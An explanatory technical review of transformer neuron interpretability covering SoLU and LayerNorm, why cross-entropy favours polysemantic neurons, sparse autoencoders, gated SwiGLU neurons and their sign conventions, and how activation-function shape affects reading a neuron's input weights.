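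Other researchers have tried SoLU in toy models of superposition. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared it with functions such as GELU and the sigmoid. The forum post *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* extends their work to 20 more functions and confirms their finding that SoLU enforces sparsity. It also reports that small changes to the activation function can greatly change the amount of superposition with little change in the loss. In contrast, Anthropic found a 30–50% penalty for SoLU alone. However, toy models have few features to store, so storing them differently may have little effect on performance.

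Hollard and colleagues used SoLU to find out which designs for image-recognition networks small enough for cheap devices depend on interference between features. They added SoLU and a LayerNorm to each design and measured how much accuracy it lost. Two versions of MobileNet, a family of networks for phones, lost nearly 50%, while ConvNeXt, a more recent design, lost about 1%. They think the MobileNets rely on overlapping features, and that this works badly when the networks have very few parameters. They then built a small network that avoids this dependence.

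The choice of normalisation explains some of this difference. The MobileNet designs normally use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its values on many images. When Hollard and colleagues replaced it with LayerNorm, the loss of accuracy shrank to 17%. When they switched ConvNeXt from LayerNorm to batch normalisation, its loss grew to 6% on average. The remaining gap suggests that the arrangement of the layers matters too.

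These losses are compatible with the language-model results, where SoLU with LayerNorm barely reduced performance. Anthropic applied SoLU to the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Hollard and colleagues applied it to each block's final output, just before the network adds it to the residual stream, so features had to compete at a point where the original designs have no activation function. A large drop in accuracy might therefore partly reflect how sensitive a design is to this particular change. SoLU also increased the overlap between features in one of the MobileNets, where they pointed in more similar directions after training with SoLU than before. The opposite should have happened if SoLU reliably gave each feature its own unit.

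Developers of the large models that people use have not adopted SoLU. *SwiGLU* (Yeh, 2026) describes a gated unit of that name as standard in many leading language models. For each neuron, SwiGLU computes two values from the input and multiplies them. Researchers interpreting current open models have to work with neurons of this kind, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) do in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Elhage and colleagues had argued that companies would adopt an interpretable design only if it performed as well as the best alternative. They found that SoLU matched the ordinary transformers of 2022, but they did not test it against a gated model.

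## Why sparse activations do not guarantee one meaning per neuron

SoLU was meant to give each neuron a single meaning by suppressing weaker activations, so that only a few neurons are strongly active at once. Researchers at Anthropic later found that the LayerNorm which restored SoLU's performance also undoes much of this suppression. They also found that training can favour neurons with several meanings even in a layer where only one neuron fires at a time.

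### LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. If every activation doubles, each activation's distance from the average doubles and so does the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. A learned scale and offset for each neuron usually follow, but they don't change this.

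The softmax denominator rescales the whole layer in just this way. Call it Z, short for e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ. Every neuron has the same Z, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

As Elhage and colleagues point out, the denominator therefore has no effect on the model's final behaviour. Someone could train the model with x · exp(x), put the denominator back afterwards and get the same predictions. Two small inputs show the cancellation:

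| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the active neurons in the second row are more than five times as strong as those in the first, but LayerNorm makes the two rows identical.

The raters who compared SoLU with ordinary models saw activations from before the LayerNorm. Some of the tidiness they saw may therefore have come from dividing by Z, which does not affect the model's predictions.

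### Two tiers of features

LayerNorm does not remove the exponential in x · exp(x), so large pre-activations still contribute much more than small ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this creates something like two tiers of features. Features that align with a neuron dominate whenever they are present. Features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales up what SoLU had suppressed.

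In a layer of 3,072 neurons, feature A might have its own neuron, with a pre-activation of 8, while feature B is spread over four others, each with a pre-activation of 4. All other pre-activations are zero.

| | Before LayerNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron, when only A is present | 3.9 | 55 |
| Each of B's neurons, when only B is present | 0.07 | 28 |
| Each of B's neurons, when both are present | 0.03 | 0.5 |

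Before LayerNorm, B's neurons stay below 2% of the value of A's neuron, so a researcher who looked only at these SoLU activations could dismiss them as noise and believe they had seen every feature. After LayerNorm, each of B's neurons reaches half the value of A's neuron when B is present alone. With GELU, B's neurons would have been easy to notice, with activations of 4 against A's 8. This is why Elhage and colleagues call SoLU a double-edged sword. The features that line up with neurons become easier to study, while the others probably become harder to study than in an ordinary model.

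### The "left/right" neuron

If LayerNorm brings hidden features back, a neuron that seems interpretable before it should seem less so after it, particularly at low activations. Elhage and colleagues collected text at many levels of activation, not just the top examples, and compared the results before and after LayerNorm. For the neurons that had seemed interpretable, they found many more examples after LayerNorm that didn't fit the apparent meaning.

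One of the researchers then counted such examples for a single neuron, which responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, as in "left knee". The researcher sorted about 1,000 examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated text was much more common at low activations after LayerNorm than before it.

The check was informal, and the person sorting the examples knew which stage each one came from. Elhage and colleagues admit that this could have biased the result, but they thought the difference was striking enough to be real. A more serious problem is that the count shows only that unrelated text is present among the examples. LayerNorm would enlarge even meaningless weak activations on any token where the rest of the layer's activations are small. To show that the model uses these weak activations, an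 experiment would have to ablate only them and measure the loss on the unrelated text, and the paper reports no such experiment.

### What the recovered performance suggests

SoLU alone made models perform worse, and adding the LayerNorm restored their performance. If features spread over several neurons were unimportant, suppressing them should have barely affected performance. Elhage and colleagues therefore took the recovery as the first real evidence, though only circumstantial, for superposition over other explanations of mixed neurons.

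The penalty is evidence against the main rival explanation, that the features are merely rotated away from the neurons. If they were, training with SoLU could have aligned them with the neurons without losing any. A lasting penalty makes more sense if there were too many features for each to have its own neuron.

SoLU can also weaken neurons that each have a single meaning. Suppose 50 such neurons are equally active on some token. The softmax leaves each with at most a fiftieth of its value, even though no feature is spread over several neurons. On a token where only one of them is active, that neuron keeps far more of its value. The layer's output weights are fixed after training, so they can't correct for a reduction that varies by token, but LayerNorm can. Some of the performance that LayerNorm recovers may therefore come from letting many single-meaning neurons be active together, which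 doesn't require superposition.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much each cause, such as superposition or rotated features, contributes to neurons with several meanings in trained models, including ordinary ones.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A natural response to the LayerNorm problem is to enforce sparsity more strictly. Bricken and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic, including models in which exactly one neuron in the layer fires on each token. These layers couldn't spread a feature over several simultaneously active neurons, so they had no superposition in the usual sense, but their individual neurons still had several meanings.

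Bricken and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models. Their example has four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, three quarters of the time, the model must spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average loss is 0.75 · ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

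| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The neuron with two meanings performs better than the clean neuron, even though it has no other neuron to share a feature with. The last column shows squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the right answer, summed over the four tokens. But the two neurons have the same squared error.

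Cross-entropy penalises large groups of contexts that the model can't tell apart disproportionately, while squared error doesn't. Under cross-entropy, a group of one adds nothing to the total loss over the four contexts, a group of two adds 1.39 and a group of three adds 3.30. Moving B out of the group of three therefore lowers the loss by 1.91, while adding it to A's group raises it by only 1.39. Under squared error, the same groups add 0, 1 and 2, so both changes are 1 and the total stays the same.

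### With many neurons

The argument from one neuron and four contexts gets stronger in a larger model, as long as contexts greatly outnumber neurons. A larger model might have 1,000 equally common contexts and 100 neurons, with exactly one neuron firing at a time. If each neuron covers ten contexts, the loss is ln 10, or 2.30. If 99 neurons cover one context each and the last covers the other 901, the loss is 0.901 · ln 901, or 6.13. The squared error is 0.9 in both cases.

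Some contexts are more common than others in real text, and this can favour clean neurons. If A makes up half of the text in the four-context example, and B, C and D make up a sixth each, a neuron that fires only on A gives a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that fires on A and B. In general, when only one neuron can fire at a time, the loss is lowest if all the neurons fire about equally often, so very common contexts have their own neurons and rare ones share neurons.

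The advantage of mixing disappears once there are enough neurons. With three on/off neurons, one each for A, B and C, the model can recognise D by all three being off, and the loss falls to zero. The cross-entropy argument therefore depends on a shortage of neurons, just as superposition does. But it also shows that when neurons are scarce, stopping them from firing together doesn't remove the incentive to mix.

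*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On small logical tasks, measures of polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, especially where neurons had carried many features. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well as more careful methods, so the number of neurons may matter more than how features are assigned to them.

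Even when a model has enough neurons for every feature, one neuron can still respond to several features. According to the survey, this happened in work by Lecomte and colleagues. The random starting weights can happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and a training penalty that encourages sparse activations can then keep both features on that neuron.

### Related and unrelated contexts

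Whether a neuron has one meaning also depends on which contexts activate it. Most people would say that a neuron that fires on German verbs and German nouns has one broad meaning, but they would call it mixed if it fired on German verbs and car insurance.

In the toy example, the neuron should come to fire on related contexts. Suppose contexts A and B have the same next token, while C and D each have their own. A neuron that fires on A and B gives a loss of 0.35, and one that fires on A and C gives 0.69. This difference in loss would lead to neurons for broad but sensible categories.

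In a real transformer, however, a neuron contributes to predictions alongside the rest of the model, which can reverse the preference. Suppose two contexts occur in Python code and two in romance novels, each with its own next token, and the rest of the model already distinguishes code from novels. The on/off neuron then only has to separate the two contexts within each kind of text.

| The neuron fires on | Loss (nats) |
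|---|---|
| One Python context and one romance context | 0 |
| One Python context | 0.35 |
| Both Python contexts | 0.69 |

The unrelated pair is now the best choice. The neuron raises the probability of one Python token and one romance token every time it fires, but this does no harm because the rest of the model already makes one of them very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point about their learned features, noting that a feature's effects on already implausible tokens may not make a difference to the model's output.

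Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. They count this as a form of superposition because the features outnumber the neurons, even though no feature is spread over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues use the word more narrowly when they say that a neuron can represent several features without superposition. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects what we can expect sparsity to fix. Making neurons fire one at a time prevents features from being spread over several neurons, but it doesn't stop them from sharing one.

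Bricken and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiments with sparse models only briefly, without giving examples of the mixed neurons or saying how common they were. It is therefore unclear whether those neurons mostly combined related or unrelated contexts, and hard to judge whether the sparse models' neurons were worse than those of a SoLU model, or by how much.

### The cost of leaving out the LayerNorm

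One way to deal with the hidden features would be to use SoLU without the LayerNorm and accept the lower performance. A weak activation would then have a weak effect on the layer's output, so the neurons would be much safer to interpret.

SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, so a SoLU model would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary one. If the training data grew in proportion, training would take roughly two to four times as much computation. The increase would be greatest for the largest models, which lost the most performance. These losses are larger than the small ones that Elhage and colleagues thought a major gain in interpretability might justify.

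The benefit is also poorly measured. The blinded ratings did not cover this version, so the only evidence is the researchers' early impression. Because of the cross-entropy argument, its neurons also might not each have a single meaning. For a large commercial model, the benefit does not seem worth doubling the size. For a small research model, doubling the size matters little, and a model with fewer hidden features could be worth having. Bricken and colleagues originally hoped for something like this, because they thought a model with only clean neurons would be very useful for research even if it performed too badly for any other purpose.

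### From new architectures to sparse autoencoders

After SoLU, the Anthropic team tried simultaneously to train models without superposition, to extract features from ordinary models after training, and to combine the two approaches. Bricken and colleagues write that they concluded from Brian Chen's experiments with sparse models and the four-context example that training models without superposition would not work. They had expected it to succeed but make the models perform much worse, and instead found a more fundamental problem.

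Jermyn and colleagues trained feed-forward layers on an artificial task and found several solutions with the same loss, some with neurons that mixed many meanings and others with neurons that each had close to one. This suggested that a small change to training could steer a model towards the second kind of solution without increasing its loss. On more realistic tasks, however, the solutions no longer seemed to have equal losses.

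Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem with cross-entropy because they don't predict text. They are trained to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activations, which doesn't reward mixing in the same way. But squared error isn't enough by itself, because the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed also uses it, and features in that model can still share neurons if they are rare enough. A feature whose value is always 1, 0 or −1, with 1 and −1 equally likely, is rare enough if it is nonzero less than a third of the time. An autoencoder therefore also needs its sparsity penalty, and many more units than the layer has neurons so that features don't have to share units.

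Bricken and colleagues also chose an autoencoder for practical reasons. It leaves the language model unchanged, so it can't make the model perform worse. They tried older methods for finding sparse features, but these were harder to run on billions of examples. They also worried that the older methods might be too powerful and recover features that the language model itself can't detect. An autoencoder is built much like a feed-forward layer, so it should be about as good at detecting features as the model is.

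Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, but this doesn't rule out changes that give many more neurons a single meaning. Barez and colleagues infer from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may move the mixing of meanings to another part. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero. The case for autoencoders has weakened since 2023, because Arora and colleagues found that what an ordinary model computes can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with autoencoder features.

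## Gated activations and the sign of a neuron's output

Most current open models use SwiGLU, a gated unit that multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. *Prox* (2026), which describes a method for running feed-forward layers sparsely, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or do nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, so the same neuron may affect the model's prediction in two different ways.

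### Two readings and four sign combinations

A SwiGLU neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

Here w_gate and w_in are separate sets of input weights, and w_out is the output vector. The activation is everything in front of w_out. Swish, also known as SiLU, is z / (1 + e^−z). Its curve is shaped much like GELU's, with a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. The second reading, w_in · x, doesn't pass through an activation function, so it can be any positive or negative number. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU.

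| w_gate · x | Swish(w_gate · x) | w_in · x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 | Adds a lot of w_out |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 | Subtracts a lot of w_out |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | Subtracts a little |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | Adds a little |

In the last row, both readings are negative and their product is positive, so the neuron adds some of its output vector even though neither reading matches. These activations are usually small, because a negative gate reading contributes a factor of at most 0.28 in magnitude. If the gate reading falls to −5, the activation shrinks to 0.07. Neither ReLU nor GELU can produce a large negative activation like the one in the second row.

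The sign of a gated neuron's activation has no meaning without the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. This reversal also swaps the positive and negative activations, so the choice of which to call positive is arbitrary.

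### One neuron, two effects

Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of the open model OLMo-7B that affects the prediction of the word "when". Its gate opens when the model isn't yet predicting "when". If the context also suggests words about time, the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "when". Otherwise, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. The strongest negative activation they found was −6.14, and the strongest positive one was 2.67. Collecting only the highest activations would therefore show the suppression but miss the promotion, which is the stronger effect. Ranking activations by absolute size could mix the two.

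The sign also matters for reading output weights. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Projecting the output vector onto the vocabulary without reversing it would suggest that the neuron suppresses "John".

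In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how many of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations. These components include neurons and comparable units in attention layers. The share was 48% in Llama-3.2-1B, 47% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4% in a GELU model that Oskin trained, and zero in GPT-2.

Oskin then named each component by the tokens its output weights promote, amplified it and checked whether the logits of those tokens rose. For components with negative activations, those logits rose only 4% of the time in Llama and 11% in Qwen, mostly because amplifying a negative activation subtracts more of the output vector. When Oskin took the sign into account, the names were right for 96% of all components in Llama and 97% in Qwen. This second result is more informative because it shows that output weights can predict a component's effect in gated models about as well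 as in GPT-2.

Training starts from random weights, and reversing the signs of w_in and w_out together doesn't change what the model computes, so a neuron is equally likely to end up with either sign convention. Even if every gated neuron used only one sign, we should expect about half of them to use the negative one. These figures therefore don't show that half of all gated neurons have two functions.

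### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's examples by all four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination occurred for each neuron and the 16 texts that produced the most extreme values. A website displays the results for a few neurons, and the full dataset covers the rest.

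Gerstner and Schütze's main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector points towards "again", while both sets of input weights point away from it. In 67.7% of the activations, the gate reading was positive and the input reading was negative, so the neuron usually subtracts "again". Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two readings to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive, because the two sets of input weights are similar. The strongest of these negative activations typically come before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", and the neuron may be ruling out "again" as a similar but wrong alternative.

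The double-negative activations, 17.3% of the total, were the easiest to interpret. The largest occur where "again" is the next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". Both readings are negative because the residual stream already points somewhat towards "again", and the neuron then strengthens that direction. These activations reach only 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so an ordinary list of top examples would have left them out. Gerstner and Schütze found no clear pattern in the two remaining combinations.

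The same neuron appears in their 2025 paper with the signs of w_in and w_out reversed, so its extremes there are 5.12 and −3.48. Descriptions of a neuron's "positive" side from two sources are comparable only if both sources use the same sign convention.

### Weak gates that still matter

The "again" neuron is a single case, and Gerstner and Schütze chose it partly because its output was unusually easy to read. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) provides broader evidence that slightly negative gate values are useful. It reports experiments on a small group of neurons with unusually distributed pre-activations, in models with GELU or SiLU. Setting only the negative pre-activations of these neurons to zero sharply reduced the models' scores on two grammar tests and had less effect on other tasks.

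As a control, the researchers did the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons, enough to raise the overall prediction error by the same amount. This did little damage to grammar and more elsewhere, so it is unlikely that the grammar tests are simply easier to disrupt. In a gated neuron, however, the input to SiLU is the gate reading, so zeroing it when it is negative removes both weak combinations in the table. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from double negatives.

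Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied double negatives in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But they also report that after they removed weak activations, adding back the double-negative ones restored the model's reasoning. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to discard double negatives, because the gate makes them small. This suggests that small activations can matter for reasoning even if removing them has little effect on average prediction error. Showing that the effect is specific to double negatives would require evidence that restoring the same number of other weak activations helps less.

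In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues treated GELU as essentially a ReLU and said they would welcome case studies of mechanisms that use GELU's negative values. The "again" neuron is an example of such a mechanism, but with the closely related Swish function.

### How input weights relate to output weights

A neuron's weights can show whether it strengthens or weakens what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze measured this with the cosine between w_in and w_out, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They call a neuron with a high cosine an enrichment neuron. For example, one detects a direction that moves the model towards "review" and adds more of it. A depletion neuron has a strongly negative cosine and removes some of what it detects.

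The gate adds a second comparison, between w_gate and w_out. If they point in roughly the same or opposite directions, the neuron reads and writes along a single axis. If they are roughly perpendicular, the neuron is *conditional*: it strengthens or weakens one thing only when it also detects another. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen "review" only when the model predicts a verb. Gerstner and Schütze sorted every neuron in 12 gated models into six classes, using a cut-off of 0.5 for the cosines.

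In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the neurons wrote to a direction similar to one they read, and in some early-middle layers about half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, w_in and w_out tended to point the same way in early-middle layers and opposite ways in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept, such as "Dublin" to "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information the model no longer needs. They did not test this hypothesis with ablations.

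In the other common pattern, w_gate and w_in were close to perpendicular. Two perpendicular vectors can still both be similar to a third. If w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1), a concept that points towards (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.7 with each. The neuron then checks for the same concept twice, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. A single check would open the gate for half of all possible directions, whereas both readings are positive for only a quarter of them.

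Checking the input twice makes a neuron's strong positive activations more selective, but not its negative ones. An input that passes the gate's check and fails the other can still produce a strong negative activation. A neuron could therefore activate positively for a precise concept and negatively for a mixture of things that only resemble it.

### Whether poles are separate units

Researchers often treat the two signs as separate units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron pole as "each sign of a neuron's activation". Choi and colleagues had already written a separate description for each sign of the neurons in Llama, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job.

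The split is mathematically justified because any number equals its positive part minus its negative part, so the term w_in · x can be written as max(w_in · x, 0) − max(−w_in · x, 0). A gated neuron is therefore exactly equivalent to two units that share a gate, have opposite output vectors, and are never active at the same time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this decomposition needs no training and introduces no error. Later layers also receive opposite vectors from the two units, so the two units have different effects on the rest of the model.

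But splitting a neuron by sign also makes the resulting units look more specialised. Suppose a neuron responds to two unrelated topics, and each is equally likely to produce either sign. Half the time the topics will have opposite signs, and the split will produce two units with one topic each. The split describes the neuron's behaviour fairly, but the resulting score isn't comparable with scores for whole neurons.

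Even if 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with a single job overall could be anywhere from zero to 90%. Between 80% and 90% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neuron, but a neuron's two jobs could be unrelated.

For some neurons, though, splitting by sign divides a single function in two. When its gate is open, a conditional enrichment neuron that detects evidence for "review" adds more evidence for it, and one that detects evidence against "review" adds more evidence against it. Both cases can naturally be described as the neuron amplifying the evidence about "review" already present in the model. About 35% of the neurons in OLMo-7B are conditional enrichment neurons.

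The poles of a neuron may also differ greatly in importance. Gerstner and Schütze report the strongest activation of each sign for six neurons, and in four of them one sign's maximum was five to six times the other's. These neurons are a selected sample from the last few layers, but they suggest that counting poles may give a rarely important pole as much weight as a dominant one.

For other neurons, two poles are too few. In the GLUScope convention, the positive pole of the "again" neuron combines clear double-negative activations with stronger ones that have no obvious pattern. Separating all four sign combinations would fix this, but it would double the number of units again. The finest split that changes the description is probably best for describing what a neuron does on a particular text. Researchers estimating how many neurons have one meaning should report results for whole neurons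 as well as for poles.

### Comparing gated and ungated models

Existing comparisons can't show whether gating itself makes neurons easier or harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze note that depletion neurons are mostly in later layers in their gated models but in earlier layers in GPT-2. They also note that OPT, a ReLU model from Meta, has early neurons that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. They conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. But GPT-2 and OPT are also older and were trained on different data, so gating may not be the cause.

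A fair test would train gated and ungated models on the same data, with the same number of parameters and several random starting points, and check that they predict text about equally well. The models would have different numbers of neurons, because a gated neuron has three weight vectors and an ungated one has two. A gated layer with 1,000 neurons has as many weights as an ungated layer with 1,500, but it has 2,000 poles. Raters would need to see the same number of examples per unit without knowing which model the unit came from, and the results would have to cover both whole neurons and poles. Splitting random directions in each layer the same way would show how much of any improvement comes from splitting alone.

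Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Oskin came close by training six models that differ only in their feed-forward units, but none of the six uses SwiGLU. Other organisations trained the gated models in the study, and they did so in different ways.

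## How the shape of the activation curve affects reading a neuron's inputs

Oskin used six models to test how well a neuron's input weights predict which tokens make it fire. The models share the design, size and training text of a small GPT-2 but differ in their activation functions. Two use the sigmoid, one uses GELU, one uses ReLU and one uses softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smooth version of ReLU. In the sixth, each neuron computes two sigmoid values, A and B. It has one output vector for "A and B", scaled by A · B, and another for "A but not B", scaled by A · (1 − B). In the GELU model, the weights predict only the few tokens that make a neuron fire most strongly.

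### Comparing predicted and actual inputs

Oskin puts each of 512 common tokens at the same position in several texts and averages the vectors that reach the neuron's layer. Multiplying a token's average vector by the neuron's input weights gives the token a score, and the K tokens with the highest scores form the predicted list. Oskin then makes the same substitutions in other texts and measures the neuron's average activation for each token. The K tokens with the highest average activations form the actual list.

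The averaging step matters because early and middle layers don't represent tokens the way the final layer does. When Oskin instead compared the input weights with the unembedding matrix, a common way to read output vectors, the two lists of eight agreed on only about 7% of tokens.

Long lists overlap partly by chance, so Oskin corrects for this:

overlap = (share of tokens in common − K/512) / (1 − K/512)

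A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the list does no better than a random list. If five of eight tokens match, the overlap is 62%. With lists of 256, a random list would match 128 tokens, so 128 matches score 0 and fewer score below 0.

### Where GELU reverses the order

ReLU, the sigmoid and softplus never fall as the pre-activation rises, but GELU falls until the pre-activation reaches about −0.75, then rises. Below that point, a token that matches the input weights less well produces a higher activation.

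| Pre-activation | GELU | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.95 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| −0.75 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| −2 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| −3 | −0.004 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If these four rows were tokens, the weights would rank them from top to bottom. The sigmoid and softplus keep that order, while GELU swaps the second and last tokens. ReLU leaves the last three tied.

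This matters because about 60% of the GELU model's pre-activations were below −0.75. To isolate the effect, Oskin kept these pre-activations and changed only the function applied to them before averaging. With softplus or the sigmoid, ranking tokens by their average pre-activation predicted 96–99% of the actual list at every length tested. With GELU, it predicted 67% of a list of eight tokens and 55% of a list of 32.

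Attention layers in the same model provide another check. Each attention head copies values, which Oskin calls channels, from the tokens it attends to, and no activation function comes between the weights and these values. With 256 candidate tokens, the overlap for channels rose from 84% with lists of eight to 90% with lists of 128, while for neurons it fell from 60% to −12%.

### Training with other functions

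A model trained with another function could have quite different pre-activations, so Oskin also trained the alternatives from scratch. The table below shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The perplexity ranges cover the training runs that reached normal quality.

| Activation function | Perplexity | Overlap, 8 tokens | Overlap, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 19.0–19.7 | 59% | −10% |
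| Sigmoid | 19.3–19.4 | 78% | 82% |
| Softplus | 19.3–19.8 | 80% | 82% |
| Two sigmoid readings | 19.2–19.4 | 79% | 83% |

The three alternatives give nearly the same overlap, although softplus has no upper limit and the sigmoid can't exceed 1. This suggests that the benefit comes from preserving the order of the inputs, and that limiting the activation adds little. Models that use the alternatives also predict text about as well as GELU models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the typical GELU model was about one percentage point better than the sigmoid and softplus models, but five to eight runs of each are too few to establish a difference that small.

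Checking model quality matters because poorly trained models can look easier to interpret. Three of the eight GELU runs trained poorly, and all three had higher overlap scores than the five that trained well. In at least two of the three, the representations of different tokens had partly collapsed together, which left less to predict.

The gap for short lists is partly due to noise in the actual lists. When Oskin measured a GELU neuron's top eight tokens twice, using different texts, the two lists overlapped by 72%, compared with 79% for a sigmoid neuron. Predictions from the weights can't be expected to do much better than that. The sigmoid model is therefore about as predictable as the test can show, while the GELU model falls somewhat short for eight tokens and fails completely for 256.

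ReLU is harder to rank against the other activation functions. Its perplexity was about 10% higher than that of the other models, and its LAMBADA scores were lower than those of every good run with another function. In the comparison with 256 candidate tokens, its overlap fell from 51% for eight tokens to 14% for 128, probably partly because a long list has to include tokens for which the neuron outputs zero, and these can't be ranked by activation.

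Averaging activations across texts can also change the order of tokens, even with a function that never decreases. Suppose one token has pre-activations of 3 and −5 in two texts, and another has 0.5 in both. The second token has the higher average pre-activation, but after ReLU the first averages 1.5 and the second 0.5. Oskin also tried ranking the tokens within each text and then averaging the ranks. With this method, ReLU had the highest agreement for eight tokens, at 76–80%, compared with 67–71% for the sigmoid and 34–38% for GELU. Oskin concludes that ReLU gains readability at the expense of quality, but when activations were averaged, ReLU was less readable than GELU for short lists. The sigmoid had higher agreement than GELU under both methods. It was about a third higher with averaged activations and about twice as high with averaged ranks.

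Another weakness is that all the alternatives also apply a sigmoid to the values that attention heads copy, while the GELU model doesn't. None of the six models combines GELU with this change, but it is unlikely to explain the overlap results, because changing only the function applied to the GELU model's own pre-activations produced the same pattern. It may, however, have made attention harder to read, since the overlap for channels with lists of eight was 65% in the sigmoid model and 52% in the ReLU model. The work also comes from one researcher and covers only one small model size.

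### Predictable inputs and single meanings

Overlap differs from SoLU's ratings, which recorded whether a person could find one theme in the text where a neuron fired most strongly. A neuron that responds to 40 unrelated tokens can have perfect overlap if its weights identify all 40. A neuron that detects a context, such as legal prose, may have one clear meaning that a test of single tokens would miss.

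Some neurons in Oskin's examples respond mostly to related tokens, and others to a mixture. The top 40 tokens for one sigmoid neuron include "city", "place", "home" and "country", but also "asked" and "course". Another responds to single capital letters along with "didn", "think" and "high". By a measure that gives more weight to stronger responses, a typical GELU neuron responded to about 115 of the 512 tokens, and a typical sigmoid neuron to about a third fewer. The sigmoid may therefore make neurons somewhat more selective, but most of its measured benefit is that it makes what they respond to easier to predict.

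The reversal should also do little harm to lists of top-activating examples, because strong activations come from the part of the curve where GELU rises. It mainly affects inputs that give the neuron an output between −0.17 and 0. Overlap gives mistakes on these inputs the same weight as mistakes on strong inputs, so a score below zero for 256 tokens may exaggerate the practical problem.

Small negative outputs can still matter. In the grammar experiments in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, removing the negative pre-activations of 1% of the neurons in each layer raised the prediction error as much as removing those of the most ordinary 20% in Qwen3 8B, 35% in Llama 3.1 8B or 50% in Mistral 7B. In Llama, the extra errors were concentrated on punctuation and on grammatical words such as determiners and auxiliary verbs. These models use SiLU, which has a similar dip. But the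 intervention removed all negative values, including those between the dip's lowest point and zero, so the results don't show how much of the effect depends on the reversed part of the curve.

### Fewer components, by most measures

Oskin also counted how many components, meaning neurons and attention channels, are involved in a single prediction. The answer depends on what "involved" means:

| Components (median) | GELU | Sigmoid | Softplus | ReLU |
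|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 90% of the net push towards the predicted token | 53 | 34 | 36 | 32 |
| Found by tracing inputs back through the model | 736 | 99 | 123 | 182 |
| Change the prediction when removed | 13 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
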